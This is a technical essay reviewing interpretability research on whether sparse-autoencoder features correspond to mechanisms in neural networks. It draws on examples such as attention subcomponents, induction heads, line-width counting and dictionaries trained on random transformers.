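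AxBench is a more independent test, in which a language model rates steered texts on whether they express the concept, how fluent they are and how well they follow instructions. Filtering by output score raised the average rating from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times compares the filtered latents with AxBench's own, lower figures for unfiltered ones. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored higher, at about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found a similar weakness in choosing latents by correlation, since the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

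*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared written descriptions of latents and neurons in four models. A language model wrote some descriptions from the inputs that most activate a unit, some from the tokens that the unit's vector promotes under the logit lens, and others from the tokens whose scores change most when the unit is amplified.

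The researchers tested every description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit was more active on the first five. For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the unit and, separately, with two random units. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right.

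Descriptions did better on the test that matched the evidence they were based on, whether inputs or outputs. For neurons in an instruction-tuned Llama model, 86% of the input-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71% of the output-based descriptions from the logit lens. For latents in Gemma-2's residual stream, 49% of the input-based descriptions passed the output test, compared with 57% of the logit-lens descriptions. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests.

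The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. One latent, for example, is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, so it contributes to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

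The input and output sides of a latent are not independent, however. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that had seemed dead because no known text activated them, and wrote prompts based on the tokens each latent promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Some of the successes may be luck, since they tried 1,600 prompts per latent, but in the residual stream the tokens a latent affects were evidently a useful clue to what activates it. One reason for the difference may be that a residual-stream latent describes a vector passing through, whereas an MLP layer transforms its input.

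### From "princess" to "her"

These experiments look at the two ends of a latent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced a whole chain of producers and users in the small language model that they had decomposed with VPD. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the parts responsible, they pruned the subcomponents down to those this prediction needs and estimated how strongly each one influences the next. The path with the largest influence on "her" begins at "princess":

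1. In the first layer, one MLP subcomponent reads the vector for "princess", and a second writes the result back to the residual stream. The second is needed on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.
2. In the fourth and last layer, a subcomponent of the attention value matrix reads this information at "princess".
3. A subcomponent of the attention output matrix writes it at "lost", where it raises the probability of "her".

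Attention moves the information from "princess" to "lost" because the model routinely attends to the previous token. The model needs the key and query subcomponents involved almost everywhere, and they have nothing to do with gender. Another path starts from "lost", where two MLP subcomponents in the third layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun likely. The one that detects verbs is sensitive to context. In "I'd like to do something like this", the model needs it on the first "like" but not on the second.

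When the researchers removed the attention output subcomponent, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The first layer runs before this subcomponent, so the information that a princess is female was still present at "princess", but the model could no longer use it to choose the pronoun. Calling the removed subcomponent "the female mechanism" would therefore be misleading. Reserving the name for the first-layer subcomponents would also be misleading, because they would not produce "her" on their own. For this one prediction, a single feature corresponds to a chain of at least four subcomponents.

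The prompt with "prince" suggests that the model handles male and female asymmetrically. The subcomponents on the corresponding path respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the "princess" prompt using only the six main subcomponents from the "prince" prompt, the model predicted "his". They infer that the model predicts "his" unless something contradicts it.

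Six subcomponents were also enough to produce "her" with probability 0.895, and the same six worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to leave in, so the six are not the whole mechanism. A larger set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of attack. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six can promote "her" but cannot suppress the computations that would predict something else. They do not claim to understand what all 150 do, so the chain is well tested as an account of how gender information reaches the pronoun but explains the prediction very incompletely.

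### Why Einstein points towards physics

If later layers read a feature in order to act on it, how they process it may also determine which direction the network uses to represent it. Braun and colleagues point to a sparse autoencoder whose latent for Einstein points in a similar direction to its latents for physics, German topics and famous people. They argue that the Einstein latent points partly in the physics direction because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to activations along that direction. On the AXRP podcast, Sharkey gave the example of Einstein, Munich and lederhosen, whose representations would all overlap because the network has to do "the German computation" to each of them.

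Let $g$, $p$, $e$ and $m$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. A component that deals with German topics reads from $g$, and one that deals with physics reads from $p$. If the network writes Einstein as $g + p + e$ and Munich as $g + m$, both components respond to Einstein, but only the first responds to Munich. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41. If no component had needed to respond to both Einstein and Munich, the network could have kept their vectors perpendicular.

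Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) explains why such overlaps are a problem for the standard theory. If features overlapped only for lack of room, as the superposition hypothesis implies, it would not matter which ones overlapped. Mendel imagines a perfect list of a layer's features that describes each one and records when it is active. Someone could use the list to build a copy of the layer's activations with the features in the wrong places. The copy would contain the same features, but a model could do less with it.

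Mendel's best evidence is the circle of weekdays, where the days are in order and not merely close together. The order is also more robust evidence than cosine similarity. An invertible change of coordinates like $A$ can make two directions look more or less alike, but it only turns a circle into an ellipse, with the days still in order. The explanation by later use is similarly robust. Whether the German component responds to Einstein depends on the product of a reading direction and a written vector, and this product is the same in any coordinates.

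Mendel cautiously suggests that the distance between features might measure how much the later computation on them differs. On this view, feature splitting would arrange the features in a tree. But Mendel notes that a tree cannot easily explain features arranged in a circle, and thinks it quite likely that a new theory will replace superposition rather than add to it. There may also be no general theory, only a separate explanation for each circle and cluster.

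The overlaps could instead come from the data. Einstein and Munich appear in similar texts, and a network might store them in similar directions for that reason alone. A reviewer who otherwise praised the post objected to Mendel including correlations between features in the standard description, because a full set of correlations contains nearly everything interesting about the directions. In ordinary text, topics that occur together also tend to need the same computations, so these explanations are hard to tell apart. A toy network could distinguish them if some of its features shared a later computation but never occurred together, and others occurred together but shared no computation.

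Sharkey told Filan that testing the idea would take either a convincing toy model of feature geometry or a decomposition method that worked on larger networks. He also warned that the idea might only "kick the can down the road", because the simple computations could turn out to have a geometry of their own. For example, if the German computation consists of separate components for German cities, German history and German clothing, and these read from similar directions, that similarity still needs explaining. Sharkey still thought this would improve on treating the latents as the basic units.

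## Mechanisms that are steps in an algorithm

Unlike the German computation, some mechanisms may not be about anything in particular. Sharkey's example on AXRP was a rotation placed between the two steps of the pentagon network. The hidden vector has to pass through the rotation whichever features are present, so no particular property of the input activates it. Sharkey thought this might be a case for thinking in terms of computational steps instead of representations.

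### A rotation in the hidden layer

Let $R$ turn the two-dimensional hidden vector by 90 degrees, and let the last matrix read along the rotated directions:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(V^T R\,W x + b), \qquad V = RW.$$

Turning two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so $V^T R W$ equals $W^T W$ and the network gives the same outputs as before. Deleting $R$ sets the hidden vector to zero, and because every entry of $b$ is negative, every output becomes zero. $R$ is therefore necessary on every input that produces a nonzero output. If a feature is a property that activates a mechanism, the feature of $R$ is roughly "the output is nonzero", which hardly describes the input.

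Splitting $R$ into smaller pieces doesn't give each piece its own features. A 90-degree rotation is the sum of two rank-one pieces, one that reads from the horizontal axis and one from the vertical. Feature 1, stored at 0 degrees, uses only the horizontal piece, but feature 2, stored at 72 degrees, uses both. Removing the horizontal piece changes the output for feature 2 from $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 0.86, 0.36, 0, 0)$, so the absent feature 3 appears to be present. No two of the five directions are perpendicular, so at most one feature can lie along an axis even if the axes are tilted. Sharkey's remark that every input uses all ranks of the rotation is therefore slightly too strong, but at least four of the five features use both pieces when they occur alone.

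A researcher could instead try one piece per feature. Let $v_1, \dots, v_5$ be unit vectors along the five directions. Because they are evenly spaced, the matrices $v_k v_k^T$ add up to $5/2$ times the identity, and so

$$R = \frac{2}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} R\,v_k v_k^{T}.$$

These rank-one pieces add up to $R$, but for an input along $v_1$, the matching piece supplies only 0.4 of the answer. The pieces for the two neighbouring directions supply about 0.04 each, and the remaining two supply about 0.26 each. With the matching piece alone, the output for feature 1 would fall from 1 to 0.13.

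If every piece were 2.5 times as large, each would suffice for its own feature, but the pieces would add up to $2.5R$. Adding a filler of $-1.5R$ would correct the total, but removing only the filler would give 2.5 times the right hidden vector. The same kind of fault ruled out the circle of eight subcomponents.

The columns of $W$ avoid this problem because they read from five perpendicular inputs. But $R$ acts after the network has compressed the five features into two dimensions, where they overlap. A linear map on two dimensions can't treat five overlapping directions separately.

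### Dense linear maps

The same arithmetic holds for the layer that Braun and colleagues imagined, which applies one linear map to $d$-dimensional activations. If $n$ directions are spread evenly through the space, each direction's piece supplies $d/n$ of the output. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 directions, that is under 8%. If each piece were scaled up to supply the whole output alone, the pieces would sum to 13 times the layer's actual weights.

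Braun and colleagues' phrase "steps in the neural network's algorithm" fits such a layer well, because its weights perform the same operation on every property that passes through it, even if there are thousands.

The argument depends on the data as well as the weights. If every hidden vector lay along one of two perpendicular directions, the rotation would split into two components, one needed for each direction, and each component would correspond to a feature.

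Whether the rotation counts as a step also depends on where one layer ends and the next begins. A developer could multiply $R$ into $W$ and obtain a network with the same outputs and no separate rotation, so the rotation may be a step only because somebody gave it its own matrix. Braun and colleagues would like a decomposition to be unaffected by changes that preserve the underlying algorithm, but they concede that APD is not yet unaffected by changes that mix layers.

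Nobody has reported a successful test of the example either. Sharkey thought the group had tried it at various points but could not remember whether it had worked, and said he was keen to see it verified. He also accepted a more extreme possibility, which he called "a bullet I'm willing to bite": in networks trained on modular addition or group multiplication, every mechanism might be active all the time, and APD would then return the whole network as one component.

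### Attending to recent tokens

Attention provides better examples, because the softmax between its parts prevents anyone from multiplying them together into a single matrix. VPD's subcomponents divide an attention score into contributions from pairs. For head $h$, the score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is, apart from a constant scale,

$$\sum_{q,k} (v_q \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_q^{h} \cdot P_{i-j}\,u_k^{h}\big)\,(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

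Here $q$ runs over the query subcomponents and $k$ over the key subcomponents. The architecture fixes the rotation $P_{i-j}$, which depends only on the distance between the tokens. The first and last factors measure how strongly the two tokens match the inputs that the pair of subcomponents responds to. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens.

In the second layer of their small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of query and key subcomponents whose middle factor is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. The model needs the query subcomponent on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in the head that attends most consistently to the previous token, but also substantial weights in other heads.

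When the researchers ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent in the layer had no distinguishable effect. Removing only this pair's contribution to the attention scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens on the prompts they examined. This is good evidence that a single operation is spread across heads. A researcher studying one head at a time would have described the same operation several times.

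This operation needs little more than the presence of a token to activate, and what it moves depends on what is there. The heads seem to read from largely separate parts of the residual stream, perhaps so that together they can carry more information, though Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence for this weak.

The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". The model needs this key on 16% of tokens. Different heads use the pair over different ranges, and one head can keep attending to a comma or line break many tokens back. The key corresponds to a recognisable feature, roughly "a boundary in the text", but the query does not. The query may contain more than one step, since it is used in both operations and VPD has trouble separating circuits that are always in use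 together.

In a third operation, one query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seem". The model usually needs it only when the verb follows a word such as "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem", and usually not in "she is a doctor". A query can affect the output only by changing where a head attends, so it matters only if an earlier token supplies a matching key. This query's feature is therefore a relation between two tokens. The subcomponent sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

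Mechanisms within one layer range from those activated by almost any token to those activated by a particular grammatical construction. The definition of a feature is informative for the mechanism that responds to the construction, but nearly uninformative for the one that attends to recent tokens. How often the model needs a subcomponent is a rough guide to how informative the definition will be.

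### Closing a bracket

Steps that are always in use also take part in specific behaviours. Given the text `< u , v`, the model predicts `>` with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the network to 158 subcomponents for this prediction and traced the information from the opening bracket to the letter "v".

1. In the second layer, the always-needed query attends from "v" to the opening bracket. Both the recent-token key and the boundary key are in use there. Several value subcomponents specialise in angle brackets or in opening brackets generally.
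2. In the third layer, a more specific query looks for an opening delimiter. What the second layer delivered helps to trigger this query, so the two layers work partly in sequence.
3. MLP subcomponents in the third and fourth layers raise the score of `>`.

The researchers ablated each stage in the original model.

| Subcomponents removed | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Attention outputs in the second layer, at "v" | 0.015 |
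| Attention outputs in the third layer, at "v" | 0.02 |
| Main MLP subcomponent in the third layer | 0.243 |
| Main MLP subcomponent in the fourth layer | 0.158 |
| Both of these MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |

Without the third layer's attention outputs, the model still predicted a closing bracket but was less reliable about which kind. The probability of a round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The two MLP subcomponents have a similar role, since removing them moves probability to other closing delimiters. A label such as "inside an unclosed angle bracket" describes the features of these parts fairly well.

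The query that fetches the information in the second layer has nothing to do with brackets, so a search for the bracket-closing mechanism that listed every part with a bracket feature would miss it. Another subcomponent, in the fourth layer's attention output, is even less specific. Removing it essentially destroys the prediction, whereas removing the layer's other attention outputs lowers the probability only to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that it acts like a bias and sets the typical size of the activations that later parts receive. If so, the model needs it to close brackets even though it carries no information about them.

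The account is incomplete because nobody has interpreted all 158 subcomponents. As in the "princess" example, a weaker test would have been misleading. When the researchers ran only the subcomponents they marked as needed, removing the second layer's attention outputs left the probability of `>` at almost exactly 1. When an adversary chose which other subcomponents to leave in, the probability fell to 0.021.

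### Copying and pointing

Induction heads are the best-known example of a step that works the same way whatever the content. They continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "zib blick" and later "zib" again, they make "blick" more likely as the next word, even though both words are invented. Filan described them on AXRP as something that "feels very much like a mechanism" and is not very representational.

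The usual circuit has two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the vector at "blick" records that "zib" came before. At the second "zib", the later head looks for a token whose predecessor matches the current one. It finds "blick", copies it and raises its score. If the earlier head writes $Mx_{j-1}$ at position $j$, the later head's score is

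$$x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, M\, x_{j-1}.$$

This value must be high whenever $x_i$ and $x_{j-1}$ stand for the same token, whichever token that is. The product of matrices in the middle resembles the rotation because it must handle every direction the tokens can take. It can't contain a separate part for each token either, because a head in Bushnaq and colleagues' model has 128 dimensions and the vocabulary has 50,277 tokens. If the tokens were spread evenly through those dimensions, each token's own part would supply about 0.25% of its match.

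Induction heads have a feature in the sense of Braun and colleagues, roughly "the current token has occurred before, and what followed it is a good guess now". This feature is a relation between positions in the text and does not refer to any particular word. A description that named words would need a rule for each pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion in all, and would hide the fact that one procedure covers every pair.

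Bushnaq and colleagues report that earlier work with SPD, a parameter decomposition method, identified induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy version of the task. VPD's clustering could still fail to group the query subcomponents with the key subcomponents, because the two may never matter at the same token.

Prakash and colleagues (2025) described a more elaborate operation, the lookback, in language models that answer questions about what characters in a story believe. Suppose Mina fills a jar with sand and Otto fills a tin with rice, and the question is what Mina thinks is in the jar. The model gives each character and object a marker for its order in the story. It keeps one copy of these markers with the word "sand" as an address and another with the question as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves a marker for the contents. A second lookback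 uses that marker to retrieve the word "sand".

In this scheme, the model can represent "first character" and "second object" with markers that don't encode who or what they are. The markers are variables, and a researcher could call them features. The operation that matches a pointer to an address is separate from the markers, and it works the same way for Mina and Otto, or for sand and rice. Swapping the markers between two stories should change which content the model retrieves, but swapping the names throughout one story should not change the procedure. Prakash and colleagues tested the first prediction by exchanging activations between paired stories, and the results supported their account.

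### Comparing two counts

A large language model contains a rotation much like Sharkey's. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model's input is tokens, which don't show the right-hand margin, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. On texts wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

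The researchers found ten dictionary latents for the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and usually two are active at once. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Using 150 perpendicular directions would waste space, and using a single straight line would make nearby counts hard to distinguish.

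To find out how near the margin is, the model has to compare its position on this curve with a position on a second curve, which represents the line width. Some attention heads do so by rotating one curve onto the other. A simplified version uses two circles. Let each character count for 2 degrees, so that a count $c$ is a unit vector at $2c$ degrees and a width $w$ is one at $2w$ degrees. If a head turns the count by a further 10 degrees, the dot product of the two vectors becomes

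$$\cos\big(2(w - c) - 10\big)^{\circ}.$$

This value is largest when five characters remain. It equals 1 for a count of 45 in a 50-character line and for a count of 70 in a 75-character line, but only 0.64 for a count of 20 in a 50-character line. The same rotation therefore compares any count with any width. In the real model, several heads use different offsets and together give a precise estimate of the space remaining. The model combines this estimate with the length of the word it predicts next. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

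Interventions support much of this. Removing the subspace that holds the character count made predictions considerably worse only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the count with the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also built character sequences that divert particular attention heads and disrupt the estimate. The experiments on the count show that the model uses it, but the account of the comparison also relies on analysing the heads' weights.

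The rotation is easier to defend as a step than Sharkey's, because it lines up two different quantities and produces a third. The model also doesn't always use it, since most text has no fixed width. But as with the colour of the sky, the feature "text wrapped at a fixed width" indicates only when the mechanism matters, not that it makes a comparison.

Gurnee and colleagues keep the description in terms of features alongside the geometric one, and call the two dual, in yet another sense of the word. Position can be described by which latents are active and how strongly, or by where the activations lie on a curve. Computation can likewise be described as a circuit of latents or as a transformation of the curve. The researchers needed the latents to get started, because their first attempts without them tested for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly and made little progress.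 But they object that latents break one operation into many small interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". The geometric description is shorter but took a lot of work to find, and it may not be available for concepts that are harder to place on a curve than a number.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, found that latents from sparse autoencoders also recovered detailed information about position. But the labels a language model wrote for these latents often missed their role in counting. A latent active between 35 and 55 characters into a line may seem to respond to the words there, and its purpose is clear only from the comparison it takes part in.

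### Describing a step by its output

One reply to all these cases is that a step's outputs can be features, even if nothing in particular activates the step. For example, the operation that attends to the previous token produces the features "the previous token was *the*", "the previous token was *cat*" and so on. If every step produces features of this kind, perhaps each mechanism has its own features after all.

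The reply works best for the comparison of counts. "About five characters remain" is a property of the text that no earlier part of the model represents, and later parts use it. Someone who knew only that the comparison produces this feature would understand a good deal about the comparison.

Under this reply, features and steps do not match one to one in the case of the previous token. One step would correspond to at least 50,277 features, one for each token in the vocabulary, and to many more if the step also carries information that earlier layers have computed about the token. The list of features also doesn't show that there is only one step, because a network could in principle produce the same features with thousands of separate mechanisms, one for each token. An ablation can distinguish these two cases. If the mechanisms were separate, removing one would abolish attention to a single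 token, but removing Bushnaq and colleagues' query subcomponent reduced attention to recent tokens in general.

The rotation is a harder case for the reply because it adds no features. The hidden layer stores feature 1 along $w_1$ before the rotation and along $Rw_1$ afterwards. It represents the same properties throughout, yet the last matrix would give the wrong outputs without the rotation. A defender of the reply could count "feature 1, stored along $Rw_1$" as a new feature, but that would abandon the idea that a feature is a property of the input.

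The reply also changes what "the feature of a mechanism" means. Braun and colleagues defined it by what activates the mechanism, and the reply defines it by what the mechanism produces. Both definitions are reasonable, and they may roughly agree for a neuron that recognises cats, but they differ widely for steps in an algorithm. An induction head, for example, is activated by a repetition and produces a prediction of the next word. Neither property alone describes the step itself, which is to look up an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

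### The strong feature hypothesis

Much work on dictionaries has nevertheless proceeded as if features could be enough to describe a network. The strongest version of this idea, the strong feature hypothesis, claims that every variable a network computes with is a direction in its activations, and that each of these directions has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both claims hold, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Few researchers may hold this view explicitly, but proposals to make a model safe by listing and checking all its features rely on something close to it.

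Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, which is only that networks represent many things as directions. That evidence does not establish the strong version, because finding many examples of one kind of representation does not rule out others.

Suppose a network repeats an internal procedure and counts the repetitions. The counter may well be a direction, and it has a definite function, but it need not correspond to any property of the input or output text. A researcher who looked only at the inputs on which it is active might never work out what it does, because its meaning comes from the procedure. Gurnee and colleagues' character count is easier to interpret, since anyone can count the characters in a line and compare.

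Daniel Dennett raised a more general objection, from the philosophy of mind, to the assumption that a system can know something only by containing an explicit representation of it. Suppose a chess-playing network moves its knight legally because it has stored a rule about knights. Some part of the network must still apply the rule to the position on the board. If that part consults another stored rule, something must apply that rule too, and the regress ends only with a mechanism that does the right thing without consulting a stored rule. Dennett called the knowledge in such a mechanism tacit.

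The objection refutes the claim that all of a network's knowledge consists of explicit features. It applies equally to recognising concepts, since a feature for cats cannot itself be what understands cats. But it doesn't settle how much of an actual network's knowledge is tacit. A language model could have a few very general tacit operations, such as copying and comparing, and explicit features for everything else. The attention findings would be consistent with this.

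AlphaZero, which plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves, suggests that important knowledge can also be tacit. It may choose a move because a long search found better positions after that move than after the others. A variable records the decision, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Current language models have no such search built in, and it would be surprising to find a complete one in their weights. Even so, a system can pursue a goal without representing it, so a catalogue of a model's features may not include its goals or plans.

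Defenders can drop the second claim and hold only that a network's variables are all directions, whether or not people can interpret them. The loop counter is then no longer a problem. Researchers could test this weaker claim by looking for a structure that clearly has a function but is not a direction. Two candidates are the circle of weekdays and the curve of character counts. In Gurnee and colleagues' study, a linear probe, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, predicted the character count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), even though the model does not store the count along a single line.

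The version of the hypothesis in which every feature is one-dimensional is false. One could save the hypothesis by widening "feature" to include circles and curves, but each widening makes it predict less, and if it allowed any shape, it would predict little about how networks store things.

MLP layers pose a different problem because their neurons apply nonlinear functions to mixtures of many directions, so they do not appear to operate on separate features. The standard explanation is the theory of superposition, which holds that such a layer approximates operations on sparse directions and that the remainder behaves like noise. In practice, the remainder evidently matters, because GPT-4's performance fell substantially when researchers replaced its activations with a dictionary's reconstruction. That drop might be due to a poor dictionary rather than a wrong theory, and no existing test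 clearly distinguishes the two.

Even if researchers identified every variable, they would still have to explain the operations on them. Under the hypothesis, the variables are directions, but the mechanisms that act on them can be nonlinear. If those mechanisms are complicated, a full list of variables tells a researcher rather little about what the network does with them. The list could still help find examples of worrying behaviour, since one clear feature is enough for that. But it would be a poor basis for guaranteeing that a model has no dangerous capability, because a capability that depends on search or another general procedure may not have its own entry.

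## Features with no computation of their own

A catalogue of features can leave out general procedures and include features that no part of the network uses. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns at one layer, from features of the model, which are the variables its computations depend on. If features and mechanisms corresponded one to one, every pattern researchers found in the activations would also be one of those variables.

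### Patterns that no later layer reads

Some patterns in a network's activations come from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, and treats them as independent. The curve still appears in the activations, and a sparse autoencoder could assign a latent to each segment of it, although none of the network's weights depend on the relationship between the two numbers.

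Computation also produces variation in the activations that the network doesn't use. For example, a layer of ten ReLU neurons can together approximate $x^2$. The network's output is the dot product of the ten activations with one fixed weight vector, so it depends on a single direction in activation space. The activations also vary along other directions as $x$ changes, with no effect on the output. In this small case, a researcher can find the relevant direction by looking at the output weights. Apollo Research also describes a layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each. Each neuron then contributes to 20 functions on average, and the activations alone don't show which directions affect the outputs.

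A dictionary can also combine variables that the network uses separately. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape independently. A sparse autoencoder with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active for each object. But using one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", is sparser because only one is active at a time. The autoencoder therefore learns the combinations, even though the network has no separate mechanism for any of them.

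Sparsity sometimes favours single features over combinations. If three features from each of two groups were usually present together, a dictionary of pairs would need nine active latents and a dictionary of single features only six. Which dictionary is sparser depends on how often features occur together in the data, and would be the same even if later layers used the pairs.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

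Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of APD and VPD, has described a network whose variables are all ordinary directions, but which no single dictionary can describe properly. The example separates three assumptions that researchers often make together:

1. Each feature is a single number.
2. Projecting the activations onto the feature's direction approximately recovers that number.
3. The activations are the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its number.

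The third does not follow from the others. Suppose a network stores 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activations, with only a few present at a time. The same 50 dimensions have axes for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. "Elephant" is a particular combination of these attributes, with coefficients of about $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ in magnitude.

Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes. One might infer that a furry animal in the room is bad news for someone with allergies, and the size direction might also serve for houses and economies. Both kinds of feature are therefore variables of the model. If $f_i$ are the animal directions and $g_j$ the attribute directions, the activation vector is

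$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} d_j\, g_j .$$

Each sum equals $a$, so adding them gives $2a$. A dictionary containing all 1,050 directions could reconstruct $a$ by halving every coefficient, but its elephant latent would then be 0.5 when the network's circuits read a value of 1.

The circuits would also look far more complicated than they are. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections in a dictionary of animals, and one that stores a fact about elephants has fifty if the dictionary contains attributes instead. With the halved coefficients, the elephant circuit gets half its input from the elephant latent and half from the attribute latents, and every other circuit has the same problem.

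Critics replied that the attributes are the real units and an elephant is a bundle of them. The network cannot represent an elephant independently of its attributes, or distinguish it from a rabbit with the same ones. Bushnaq answered that calling the attributes basic does not remove the circuits that read the elephant direction. Every feature is also a combination of neurons, but that doesn't make a description in terms of neurons easy to follow. The network can also represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant vector. This changes the elephant reading by only about 0.14, so the circuits for elephant facts still respond. The network can't set all fifty attributes freely at once, but a network that stored its features in random directions would have a similar limit.

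Another critic imagined fine-tuning the network on the Scrabble score of each animal's name. New circuits might read the old combination of attributes plus a new Scrabble direction, while the old circuits still read the old combination alone. A tool that labelled the old combination "elephant" would then have trouble with the new one. Bushnaq agreed that a tool should not merge the two and said it should report two related features. That is reasonable, but it makes the number of elephant features depend on what the circuits read.

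Bushnaq also suggested that the example would still work if each animal had its own label, stored in 50 further dimensions, though he had not checked this carefully. That version is weaker because the 50 attributes and 1,000 labels would add up to the activations exactly, and each latent would have the value that the network's circuits use. A circuit that read an animal's whole direction would still connect to many latents, but there would be no double counting. The strong form of the counterexample therefore requires animals that consist entirely of shared attributes.

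Nobody has shown that a real network is built this way, but Bushnaq expects it to be common, because there is no particular reason for different circuits to use the same set of directions. He proposes finding the circuits first and inferring the features from what they read and write, which would recover both the animals and the attributes. This is a good argument for defining features by mechanisms, and against expecting a dictionary's entries to match those mechanisms one to one.

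### Dictionaries trained on random networks

To find out how much of a dictionary's apparent meaning could come without any learned computation, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

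- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- the same, but keeping the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so that no word had a consistent representation.

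For 100 latents from each dictionary, a language model wrote an explanation of what activates the latent, then used that explanation to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated it. In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower. Measures of how well the dictionaries reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models.

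One explanation is that random weights preserve structure in the input. If an input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz$, then a random matrix turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The same sparse list $z$ describes the output, with the columns of $WD$ as the new directions. A dictionary can recover these features even though $W$ contains nothing specific to any of them. Random layers with ReLU may also make activations sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, a sparse autoencoder could describe the output almost as compactly as it could for sparse inputs. They leave open whether preserving sparsity in the input or creating it matters more in transformers.

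The latents of trained and random models do differ. In the trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract features. In the randomised models, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The usual scores don't reflect this difference because a latent that responds to a single token is easy to explain correctly, for example as "active on the word *serendipitous*". Heap and colleagues stress that dictionaries may well capture learned computation in trained models, but that high average scores are not enough to show it. They also cite a study of chess-trained transformers in which dictionaries recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

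A random network carries token identities forward, so it does something with these features. But the same weights carry all of them, as in a dense linear map, and researchers cannot split those weights into one piece per feature. The experiment shows that an interpretable latent need not have a mechanism of its own.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary instead. They fixed the latents' directions at random values in some dictionaries and the encoder in others. In a third kind, they required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The third constraint is fairly loose, since a direction can move up to 37 degrees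 and pick up a good deal of real structure. The results still show that the standard scores are weak evidence that a dictionary found the right directions.

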